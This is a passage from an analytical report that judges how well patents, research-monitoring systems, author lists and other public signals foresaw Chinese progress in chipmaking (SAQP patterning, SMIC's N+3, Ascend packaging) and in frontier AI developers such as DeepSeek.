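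Steps 1 to 3 alone are called double patterning, which can reduce a 76 nm pitch to 38 nm. A chipmaker without EUV machines therefore needs more than double patterning for any pitch below 38 nm. In *Two-Dimensional Metal Routing with SAQP-Class Patterning*, Frederick Chen, a semiconductor researcher who blogs as chentfred, puts the limit for quadruple patterning at 19 nm.

SAQP produces long parallel lines, but wiring needs breaks where one connection ends and another begins. The factory has to cut or block the lines at exactly the right places, often with additional masks. Each mask adds cost and another chance of error. Much of the recent invention in this area concerns these cuts.

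### What the two patents disclose

SiCarrier, a state-backed maker of chip-making equipment in Shenzhen that works closely with Huawei, owns the first patent, CN117080054A. The patented method targets a pitch of 28 nm, typical of the tightest wiring on 5 nm chips. Chen explains in *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique* that classical SAQP puts the second spacers directly onto lines defined by the first, whereas SiCarrier cuts the first spacers with a second mask before adding the next film. SiCarrier then fills the remaining gaps with another material and uses a third mask to mark where that material should block the final etching.

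With this method, the wiring layer may need only three masks. Chen thinks this could compare well even with EUV, which also has difficulty printing lines 28 nm apart in one exposure. The low mask count depends on designers keeping the breaks in the wires far enough apart. In the forum thread Nenni began, *Huawei Tests Brute-Force Method for Making More Advanced Chips*, one specialist doubted that one mask per set of cuts would be enough and had expected two.

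Huawei's application, CN117751427A, has "self-aligned quadruple patterning" in its title, but another specialist in the thread argued that it extends a different technique, called SALELE. In SALELE, a factory prints and etches one set of lines, then prints and etches another set between them, with spacers to keep the two sets apart. The specialist said Huawei would repeat the printing and etching to get four sets, estimated that this would take seven or eight masks, and feared a yield close to zero. Huawei said the benefit was greater freedom in designing circuit patterns.

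If the specialists are right, the two patents have the same goal but mostly different methods. The forum comments are anonymous, and nobody has published a test of either process, so the estimate of near-zero yield is an informed opinion. Still, an analyst who read only the news would have missed the disagreement.

### From filing to phone

Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Tests Brute-Force Method for Making More Advanced Chips* (2024) reported on both patents on 22 March, the day Huawei's application became public.

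| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2021 | SiCarrier files its patent application |
| Late 2023 | The patent office grants SiCarrier's patent |
| 22 March 2024 | The patent office publishes Huawei's application, and Bloomberg reports on both |
| Late November 2025 | Huawei presents the Mate 80 phones with the Kirin 9030 |
| 11 December 2025 | TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, identifies SMIC's N+3 process |
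| 13 March 2026 | TechInsights publishes an analysis of the chip's structure and materials |
| 14 June 2026 | Ahmad and Wagner publish detailed measurements |

Asia Times' *China to make 5nm chips with SAQP process* (2024) gives the filing date for SiCarrier's patent, but the reports give none for Huawei's application. If the patent office published the application after the usual 18 months, Huawei filed it, or an earlier version abroad, around September 2022.

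The phone came out about 50 months after SiCarrier filed its patent application. Readers of Bloomberg's story had 20 months' notice, five times the median lead time for papers on language models. This fits the expectation that patents give earlier warning of hardware than of software.

### How the 5-nanometre forecast turned out

Bloomberg wrote cautiously that the technique "may allow" the companies to make advanced chips, which is hard to prove wrong because it only claims that something is possible. In the version that TechCentral reprinted, Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights considered quadruple patterning good enough for 5 nm chips but expected China to need EUV machines in the long run. Other outlets were more specific. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC and Huawei could use quadruple patterning for China-made 5nm chips* took the patents as confirmation that SMIC planned to use the technique for its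 next processes, a claim that can be checked against those processes.

The forecast was broadly right about the technique. Ahmad and Wagner found that the lowest layer of wires in the Kirin 9030 has a pitch of 32.5 nm, below the limit for double patterning, and that the shape of the wires is consistent with SAQP. The equivalent layer in SMIC's previous process, N+2, had a pitch of about 40 nm, which double patterning can produce. The change was therefore in the wiring, the part of the chip that SiCarrier's patent covers. Their measurements don't establish whether SMIC used SiCarrier's sequence, Huawei's or the classical one. TechInsights has since reconstructed the full set of masks in *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, which could help settle this.

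The forecast of density was wrong. On 1 December 2025 Ganti, in *Huawei inches closer to 2 nm-class node without EUV*, still called the Kirin 9030 Huawei's first 5 nm-class phone chip. Ten days later TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classed the process as an improved version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, "significantly less scaled" than 5 nm processes from TSMC, the Taiwanese market leader, and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner compared it with N6, an older TSMC process from the 7 nm family:

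| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the lowest wires | About 40 nm | 32.5 nm | About 40 nm |
| Pitch of the transistor gates | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | Not given | 113.4 | 107.7 |

A standard cell is a small block of transistors that designers use to build larger circuits. The reductions in gate pitch and cell height imply that a cell on N+3 takes up 18% less area than one on N+2. But N+3 is still 18% short of the density that Ahmad and Wagner estimate SMIC would need to match TSMC's N5, about 138 million transistors per square millimetre.

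Wire spacing alone is not enough to judge the density forecast, because no single measurement defines generation names such as "5 nm". Tom's Hardware's *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans* gives typical pitches of 36 to 38 nm for 7 nm chips and 30 to 32 nm for 5 nm chips. N+3 falls just outside the 5 nm range, so someone who looked only at pitch might have scored the forecast as correct. By the same rule, Intel's newest laptop processors, with a pitch of 36 nm, would count as 7 nm chips, but Intel makes them on its 18A process, which has a much higher transistor density than N+3.

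Density is also a poor guide to energy efficiency, which matters in data centres full of accelerators. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's small efficiency core does 20% more integer calculations than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work with the same energy. Part of this difference comes from Huawei's core design rather than SMIC's manufacturing.

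The patents did not say when the new process would enter production. A forecast that Huawei's next chip would use it would have been wrong twice, because the Kirin 9010 and 9020 both still used N+2. A forecast of chips with true 5 nm density had still not come true by June 2026, 27 months after Bloomberg's report.

The yield is unknown because neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes it, and a teardown can only examine chips that worked. It was evidently high enough for Huawei to sell an expensive phone, but a wide range of yields would have allowed that, particularly if Huawei was willing to accept high costs to avoid relying on foreign suppliers. The warnings in 2024 about expensive production therefore remain plausible but unconfirmed.

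### How much the patents added

A forecaster could have predicted the technique without reading either patent. According to a specialist in Nenni's thread, engineers at Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, published the first paper on the basic form of SAQP in 2011. Bits&Chips notes that the technique was popular in the 2010s, before EUV machines arrived. *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density* discussed using SAQP for the fins of 7 nm and 5 nm chips. Intel used SAQP for its first 10 nm processors and had serious trouble producing them.

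SMIC also had few alternatives. It could not buy EUV machines, and its wire spacing was already close to the limit for double patterning, so any process with noticeably tighter spacing would need quadruple patterning or several separate exposures.

Suppose a forecaster already thought there was an 80% chance that SMIC would use SAQP for the wires in its next process. Suppose also that companies around SMIC would file such patents in 90% of cases where it planned to use the technique, and in 60% of cases where it didn't, because companies also patent ideas they are only exploring. The patents would then raise the forecast from 80% to

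(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 86%

These probabilities are invented, but the result would be similar for any forecaster who understood SMIC's position. The patents would have been more useful to someone who believed Chinese chipmakers could not get past 7 nm.

The patents gave some information about who was involved. SiCarrier was a secretive company, and its patent connected it to a specific problem in advanced chip-making. But the patent doesn't show whether SiCarrier's method or machines played any part in making the Kirin 9030. The United States put SiCarrier on a trade blacklist in December 2024, along with many other Chinese equipment makers.

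Other signals appeared at about the same time. Asia Times, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Naura, a large Chinese equipment maker, decided in December 2023 to develop technology for SAQP and began research in March 2024. Analysts at Citigroup expected the technique to increase Chinese demand for etching machines. Equipment orders might have been a better guide than the patents to when production would start, since a factory buys machines in quantity only when it intends to use them.

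### Patents read as signs of 3- and 2-nanometre chips

In the same year as Bloomberg's report, Tom's Hardware, linking to a Huawei patent, reported that the company was planning to use quadruple patterning for 3 nm chips. Readers replied that the patent was several years old and didn't mention 3 nm. A specialist in Nenni's forum thread, *Huawei patent reveals 3nm-class process technology plans*, thought the article had confused the patent with another Huawei application.

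That other application may be the one reported in late 2025 as a plan for 2 nm chips. Huawei filed it in June 2022, according to Li's *Huawei patent reveals DUV method to replicate 2nm-class chipmaking without EUV*. Chen noticed the Chinese version more than three years later, and reports by Ganti and others followed. Yahoo Finance's *Huawei's 2022 patent details novel technique to make 2-nm-class chips without EUV* (2025) describes a "metal integration technique" for wires with a pitch below 21 nm.

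Specialists had probably seen the invention before. In March 2024 one of them pointed out an international application that Huawei had filed through WIPO, numbered CN2022/097621 and titled "A method of metal integration for fabricating an integrated device". The title and year match, although nobody appears to have confirmed that the two documents describe the same invention. If they do, the idea was already three years old when it appeared in a second database and the press treated it as a breakthrough in late 2025. Anyone who searched international filings could have found it at least 20 months earlier.

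The readings also differ on the pitch the invention could achieve. The forum specialist thought it could reach 12 nm, while the later reports put it at around 21 nm. Ganti noted doubts about whether a factory could use the method with an acceptable yield.

Chen reports in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* that SMIC first filed its own patent application in October 2024, aiming for a minimum pitch of 24 nm, in the range of 3 nm and 2 nm chips. SMIC would use SAQP in only some zones of the chip. In others it would use a looser form of double patterning that gives designers more choice over the width and spacing of wires. Chen concludes that the aim is flexibility and that the design would sacrifice density, which is nearly the opposite of what a reader would conclude from the 24 nm figure alone.

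N+3 is the most advanced SMIC process that independent measurements have confirmed so far. Ahmad and Wagner outline two possible successors. N+4 would reach roughly the density of TSMC's N5 and would be harder to develop than N+3 was. N+5 would move the power wiring to the back of the chip and reach about 164 million transistors per square millimetre. Both are estimates of what SMIC might do, not 3 nm or 2 nm processes on the market.

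Huawei is also pursuing LogicFolding, a technology that splits a circuit between stacked layers of silicon to shorten the wires between its parts. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reports that Huawei's chip chief, He Tingbo, announced the technology in May 2026 and said the company would make 1.4 nm chips by 2031. Huawei counts the transistors in every layer over a given area, so its figures aren't comparable with those for ordinary chips. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that Huawei's 2031 target is 295 million transistors per square millimetre, while the same method gives about 460 million for an AMD accelerator due in 2026.

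China may eventually have its own EUV machines. Notebookcheck's *Kirin 9030 Pro teardown reveals China's new playbook for advanced chipmaking*, citing Reuters, describes a Chinese prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Reuters' sources considered 2030 a realistic date for the first working chips. SMIC might then have less need for some of the complicated methods in these patents.

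### Packaging patents and the Ascend accelerators

Packaging patents bear more directly on AI. Packaging here means joining several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon, so that they work as one chip. This helps manufacturers with low yields, because they can make smaller dies, test them and join only those that work. With 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 9% of dies with an area of 8 square centimetres would work, compared with 30% of dies half that size.

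In April 2022 the Chinese patent office published a Huawei application on stacking dies. Three years later Huawei was shipping the Ascend 910C, an accelerator that combines two processor dies but places them side by side. A forecaster could have used the application to predict correctly that Huawei would join dies to make up for its less advanced manufacturing, but would have wrongly expected the dies to be stacked. Predicting that Huawei would join dies was also fairly safe, because AMD had been selling processors made of several dies since 2017.

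The application did not help predict who would make the silicon. Engineers who opened samples of the 910C in 2025 found dies made by TSMC, even though American rules barred TSMC from supplying them to Huawei. For a time, Huawei's supply of AI chips therefore depended partly on how many dies it had obtained from abroad, a number unrelated to Chinese patents.

A later patent application, however, was a poor guide to Huawei's next product. In mid-2025 journalists linked the application, for a processor with four dies, to an expected accelerator called the Ascend 910D. In September Huawei announced a three-year plan for its AI chips that went from the 910C to the 950 series, with no 910D. The application could still prove informative about technique if Huawei uses four dies in a later model.

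The number of accelerators Huawei can sell will also depend on how many factories can make the dies. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. This could increase the supply of AI chips without any new invention.

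## Monitoring Chinese institutions and researchers

Outsiders can also learn whom a laboratory employs, who funds it and how much computing power it has, which counts of papers and patents leave out. CSET, which made the forecasts for research clusters, also tried to use such information to monitor Chinese AI continuously. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe a prototype "watchboard" for Chinese work on general AI, by which they mean software that can cope with a broad range of unfamiliar situations. They published the paper two and a half years before R1, so readers can now compare what they chose to monitor with what happened.

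### How the watchboard worked

CSET's team centred its work on a relational database that linked records of people and organisations. The team filled it from four sources: an initial list of about 30 institutions, speakers at conferences on general AI since 2009, scientists at Chinese institutes for brain-inspired AI, and author details from keyword searches of Chinese journals. Analysts could then map who worked where, who wrote together and who cited whom.

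Software periodically searched for a list of English and Chinese keywords in this database, CSET's collection of scholarly literature (which included CNKI, arXiv and Web of Science) and the internet, including feeds from Google News and LexisNexis. It removed duplicates and produced alerts, which people read to decide what to add to the database.

Hannas and colleagues expected to keep between 100 and 200 keywords, ranging from "transfer learning" and "common sense" to "cyborg" and "brain in a vat". The list had no term for language models, transformers or mixtures of experts, although GPT-3 was two years old, and it included reinforcement learning only in a specialised form. "Parameter" was on the list, so an alert might have included the paper that introduced GRPO, but it would probably also have included nearly every other machine learning paper.

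The team also listed broader signs of progress. Some were sensible, such as larger budgets, new buildings, purchases of computing power and well-known researchers ceasing to publish. Others were harder to connect with AI, such as increased breeding of monkeys for research. The team gave no thresholds for these signs and was not yet trying to measure progress.

People did most of the work. Hannas and colleagues proposed a staff of eleven for a minimal version, including six Chinese linguists. They estimated that China's own system for monitoring foreign science had a staff of 100,000. A year later CSET wrote that it could not sustain such labour-intensive work without a national programme.

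### Xiamen and Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues describe one success and one failure in monitoring. The success involved Xiamen University, where the researcher Hugo de Garis ran a project to build an artificial brain from 2008 to 2011. A worldwide survey of general AI projects dropped the university in 2017. When CSET's team searched again in 2021, it found a new AI institute there with an unusually high number of tenure-track posts, and a professor who said the key to general AI was solving "catastrophic forgetting", a network's loss of old skills as it learns new ones.

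The university's researchers had also written papers with organisations that the team believed were pursuing general AI: 93 with Tencent, 46 with Huawei, 24 with Baidu, 16 with the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) and 11 with Alibaba. But these totals cover all joint papers, so many may have nothing to do with general AI. Hannas and colleagues accept that the papers prove only collaboration. They also found no "hot" programme at Xiamen but called this "likely a distinction without a difference", a standard so loose that it is hard to see what they would have counted as a false alarm.

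The failure involved Wuhan University. In mid-2021 the team ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers they had published in CNKI journals in 2020, and was surprised to find the university's School of Information Management in second place.

| Organisation | Papers, 2015 | Papers, 2020 | Rank, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 777 | 1,316 | 1 |
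| Wuhan University, School of Information Management | 1,037 | 1,249 | 2 |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 345 | 632 | 17 |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology (Wuhan) | 459 | 595 | 20 |

The school had already ranked first in 2015, so the signal had been visible for years. The team had also noticed a $10.2 million government grant to a professor in Wuhan for brain mapping, but dismissed it as an outlier. The grant was nearly 90 times the average for the AI and brain projects the team was tracking. In May 2021 a large AI computing centre opened in Wuhan, and CASIA and Huawei announced plans for a general AI platform there. CASIA presented a 100-billion-parameter model that July, with computing support from the Wuhan centre.

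Hannas and colleagues ask whether they could have foreseen Wuhan's rise, but it is also unclear how significant that rise was. The School of Information Management is best known for library and information science, so many of its AI papers probably deal with searching and sorting documents. None of the companies that build China's leading models is headquartered in Wuhan or Xiamen. Judged by later frontier models, the watchboard's success was a false alarm, and an earlier alert about Wuhan would also have been one.

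The ranking itself was also a poor place to look. Universities and their schools took all 20 places, and no company appeared.

### The list of institutions as a forecast

The starter list has 30 entries but 29 institutions, because CASIA appears twice. Hannas and colleagues chose them for their standing, accomplishments, published research and declared intentions. The table compares the list with the nine companies introduced at the start of this report as developers of general-purpose models.

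| Company | Founded | On the 2022 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 1998 | Yes |
| Alibaba | 1999 | Yes |
| Baidu | 2000 | Yes |
| Xiaomi | 2010 | No |
| ByteDance | 2012 | No |
| Zhipu AI | 2019 | No |
| MiniMax | 2021 | No |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Did not exist |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Did not exist |

As a forecast of who would build these models, the list was right about 3 of its 29 names, or 10%. It included 3 of the 9 companies that built them, or 3 of 7 excluding the two that nobody could have listed. The three correct names, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, were also the easiest, since anyone asked in 2022 to name China's big internet companies would have named them.

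The result is worse for the companies with the most prominent models of 2026, which are arguably Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Of these, only Alibaba was on the list. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not yet exist, so the real oversights are ByteDance and Zhipu AI. The list also omitted MiniMax, which was about half a year old, and Xiaomi, which was then known for phones, but those omissions are easier to excuse. Hannas and colleagues had warned that they might miss something "hiding in plain sight", and ByteDance fits that description.

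This is a harsher test than the team set itself, because the team wanted to cover every possible route to general AI, and some of those routes could still matter. Twenty of the 30 entries were for brain-inspired AI, brain-computer interfaces or chips modelled on the brain. Only ten were for the conventional route, which has so far produced the strongest models. The emphasis on the brain reflected expert opinion at the time. In the team's 2020 survey of Chinese AI researchers, 74% thought brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI.

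Companies' stated aims were also a weak guide. In a note, Hannas and colleagues name three smaller companies that claimed to be working on general AI (Cyntek, Galaxy Eye Technology and IVFuture), but none has become known for a frontier model.

The people on the list were better leads than the institutions. The entry for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence names Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who led its Wudao model and helped found Zhipu AI. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, also worked on Wudao. Following everyone on that project might have led an analyst to two of the five most prominent developers. But most of Wudao's large team did not go on to found a company, so many of those leads would have been no use.

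### CSET's study of 850 papers

In 2023 CSET followed up by looking at the research itself. Its analysts divided the unsolved problems of general AI into a dozen areas, including reasoning, memory, robotics and learning from few examples, and searched for each in English and Chinese. They selected papers based on the journal's standing, the funder, citations, downloads and an expert's opinion, which counted double. They then searched for more work by the same authors and others, which brought the collection to 850 papers, nearly all from 2018 to 2022.

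CSET concluded that Chinese scientists were working on all of these areas and that China's claims to be pursuing general AI were therefore genuine. It found more than 2,000 authors, and it found that the work was concentrated in Beijing and was helped but not driven by foreign contributions. CSET removed thousands of papers on routine applications, such as self-driving cars and face recognition.

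The first conclusion is less informative than it sounds, because the analysts searched for papers in each area and were almost certain to find some, given how many China publishes. Finding papers doesn't show that the work was good or likely to lead to a product. Generative AI was one of the areas but "not a specific focus", and CSET regarded the debate between language models and brain-inspired approaches as far from settled.

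The study also seems to confirm the 2022 list, but its method was bound to favour organisations that CSET already knew. CSET checked 20 of the listed organisations and found 17 among the authors' affiliations, with an average of 25.2 papers each, compared with 3.9 for all Chinese institutions. The analysts had collected papers partly by searching for scientists they knew from earlier CSET studies and by visiting the websites of Chinese AI institutes.

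The concentration in Beijing is probably real but smaller than reported. CSET attributes 587 papers, or 70% of the total, to five Beijing institutions, but it adds up their separate counts, so a paper with authors from two of them counts twice. The counts for the 12 most productive institutions add up to 883, more than the number of papers in the study, so double counting must be common.

All 12 are universities or public research institutes, as are the main employers of the ten most productive authors. An official who read the study in 2023 would have learned a lot about China's academic research but would have had no reason to look at a new company owned by a hedge fund.

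### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek's papers were a more direct way to study the company, because they listed its staff. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the 223 people credited on five DeepSeek papers, from its first language model in January 2024 to R1. The study used OpenAlex, which had affiliation data for 201 of them. Of these, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year.

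Zegart and Johnston also dispute the idea that DeepSeek relied on inexperienced researchers. DeepSeek's authors had a median of 249 citations, compared with 338 for the researchers listed on OpenAI's o1 system card. But DeepSeek's authors had a slightly higher median h-index, 7 compared with 6. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which they have h papers with at least h citations each.

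The Hoover Institution, a Stanford think tank, updated its study in June 2026 to include the papers on V3.2 and V4, which raised the number of authors to 356. Among the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Of those who had moved between countries, 70.3% had ended up in China, and how long someone stayed in the United States did not predict whether they would return.

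The median author's citations rose from 249 to 681 between the two studies, which Hoover attributes partly to the attention DeepSeek's 2025 work received. The rise therefore followed the company's success and could not have helped predict it.

#### Whose careers are these?

Some of the career histories probably belong to other people, because OpenAlex matches papers to authors and many Chinese researchers have the same name in the Latin alphabet. The American institutions it links to DeepSeek's authors include Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer, a cancer centre in Houston, and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. OpenAlex shows Liang Wenfeng moving back and forth between China and the United States, but according to published accounts, he studied at Zhejiang University and then built his career in China.

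A profile that mistakenly combines three people called Wenfeng Liang will have more employers and more citations than any one of them, so it will look like the record of a successful researcher who has worked in several countries. Such errors may help explain why authors with American affiliations had a median of 565 citations, more than twice the median for all authors. They also mean that the true share of purely Chinese careers may be higher than 55%.

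#### What an analyst could have seen before R1

Most of the names were public early enough to be useful. The V2 paper credited 105 people with research and engineering in May 2024, and the V3 report credited 148 in December. An outsider could therefore have known eight months before R1's release that DeepSeek had a substantial research staff, and just before the release that the staff had grown by about 40%. In June 2024, the paper on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a programming model, named Daya Guo, Dejian Yang, Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao as its four core contributors. All four were later core contributors to R1.

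This would have helped an analyst who doubted that DeepSeek was serious. It would have been much weaker as a forecast, because Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek only with OpenAI. To treat the team's composition as a signal, an analyst would need to know whether it differed from that of teams at Baidu, Zhipu AI or Baichuan, which they did not study. If most Chinese laboratories employ similar people, the author list could not have singled out DeepSeek.

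Zegart and Johnston also describe the five papers as all of DeepSeek's openly available research, but they leave out the 2024 papers on its mixture-of-experts design and on GRPO.

Author lists may be more useful for noticing when people leave, but they still need checking because DeepSeek's reports also credit former staff. Hoover reports that a core group of 31 people has appeared on all seven papers, but this doesn't mean they all still work there. Fuli Luo, one of the 31 in the 2025 study, announced in November 2025 that she had joined Xiaomi's model team. An analyst trying to guess who would build the next strong model would have learned more from her move than from the stable author list.

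### Signs of the next "DeepSeek event"

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *Predicting the Next ‘DeepSeek Event’*. The analysis looks beyond research and suggests that outsiders could have noticed the company from its recognition by the state, its location near leading research institutions, its network of affiliated companies and its computing clusters.

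DeepSeek's government recognition came mostly through its parent company, High-Flyer. The science ministry named a High-Flyer company a national "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and again in 2023. By the Jamestown Foundation's own figures, 13,191 companies in Zhejiang, the province that includes Hangzhou, received that status in 2023, up from 8,463 in 2020. Even if all nine of the main Chinese AI developers had been among the 13,191, they would have made up less than 0.1% of the total. Hangzhou also called the company an "innovative medium and small enterprise", a title it gave to 1,273 others.

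A more selective sign was that DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of 30 main drafters of a national standard. But the standard covers automated decisions based on personal information, which has little to do with training language models. It is also unclear when an outsider could have known about the company's role. Jamestown dates the plan for the standard to March 2023 and the founding of the Beijing company to May, so the company presumably joined the drafters after the plan was made. Liang's meeting with China's premier was no use as an early warning, because state media reported it on the day DeepSeek released R1.

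A company's location narrows the search little more than its high-tech status does. In November 2023, High-Flyer took 2,000 square metres of research space in Zhongguancun, Beijing's main technology district. Google, Intel and Alibaba had offices at the same address, and many other technology companies work in the district. Internet users speculated that DeepSeek had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences because one of the academy's institutes was on the same street, but Jamestown found no evidence of such ties.

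Jamestown traces DeepSeek's intellectual property to five affiliated companies, including Ningbo Jimi and Shanghai Jimi, whose names someone searching for "DeepSeek" would not recognize. Knowing these names would help an analyst find patents and job advertisements, but only after deciding to investigate DeepSeek.

Computing power was by far the best of the four signs. By 2021 High-Flyer had put more than a billion yuan (about $137 million) into two clusters, Firefly-1 and Firefly-2, and had written about them on its website. In May 2023, 36Kr reported that High-Flyer was one of at most five Chinese companies with over 10,000 advanced chips, which was few enough for an analyst to investigate properly.

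In 2021, High-Flyer's clusters could have been just for trading shares, which was the company's business. That explanation became much less likely after High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would work on general AI. Together, the clusters and the announcement gave good reason to watch the company 20 months before R1. CSET's watchboard included concentrations of computing power as an indicator, but its list of institutions contained no hedge funds.

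Jamestown expects the next "DeepSeek event" to come from a company with a similar network of affiliations. But it worked backwards from one success, so it cannot show how many companies had such networks and never released a strong model. Using computing power as an indicator has the same weakness in principle, but few companies own clusters of that size, so it would be fairly easy to check whether each one released a strong model.

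### Access to Chinese records

All these methods depend on records that foreigners may be unable to access. In March 2023, CNKI told foreign libraries that it would suspend access to dissertations, conference proceedings and some statistical collections from April, after China tightened its rules on sending data abroad. Journals mostly stayed available. The loss of dissertations matters because CSET judged from titles that a larger share of dissertations than of journal articles might be relevant to general AI. CSET had already done its 2023 study without the full texts of dissertations, because Georgetown's library did not subscribe to them.

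That spring The Wall Street Journal reported that Wind, a Chinese financial data service, and commercial databases of company records such as Qichacha had restricted foreign users. In March 2024 China relaxed its rules on exporting data, including data from academic cooperation that contains no personal or "important" information. The change removed some legal obstacles but did not require companies to reopen their databases. Some material was still accessible in February 2025, when Jamestown's analysis drew on Chinese recruitment sites and High-Flyer's website.

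Sources outside China have also closed. CSET's merged collection of literature included Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft retired at the end of 2021, and Papers With Code, which Meta shut down in July 2025. These closures hardly affect the study of DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, which post their papers in English on arXiv, but they have more effect on the study of university research.

Even with full access, translation causes errors. CSET's bilingual keyword list translates "architecture search", a way of designing neural networks automatically, using the Chinese word for the architecture of buildings. The list also expands RSI, which in writing on AI usually stands for recursive self-improvement, as "relative strength index", a measure used by share traders. Searches with these terms would miss relevant papers or return irrelevant ones, and an analyst who saw no alerts might conclude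 that no relevant research was under way.

Researchers' names are even harder to match. Written Chinese uses thousands of characters, but Mandarin has only about 1,280 distinct syllables, counting tones, and the Latin spelling usually omits the tones, so dozens of characters can share one spelling. English-language journals also often cut given names to initials. CSET's analysts, who had worked on the problem for decades, could not match 30% of first authors on English-language papers to their Chinese names.

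Some research is never made public. CSET notes that countries seldom share strategic work, and companies have their own reasons for secrecy. The watchboard's indicators included the disappearance of important researchers, which might reveal some of this hidden work. But an analyst can easily miss that a scientist called Wei Zhang has stopped publishing, because others with the same name will keep publishing.
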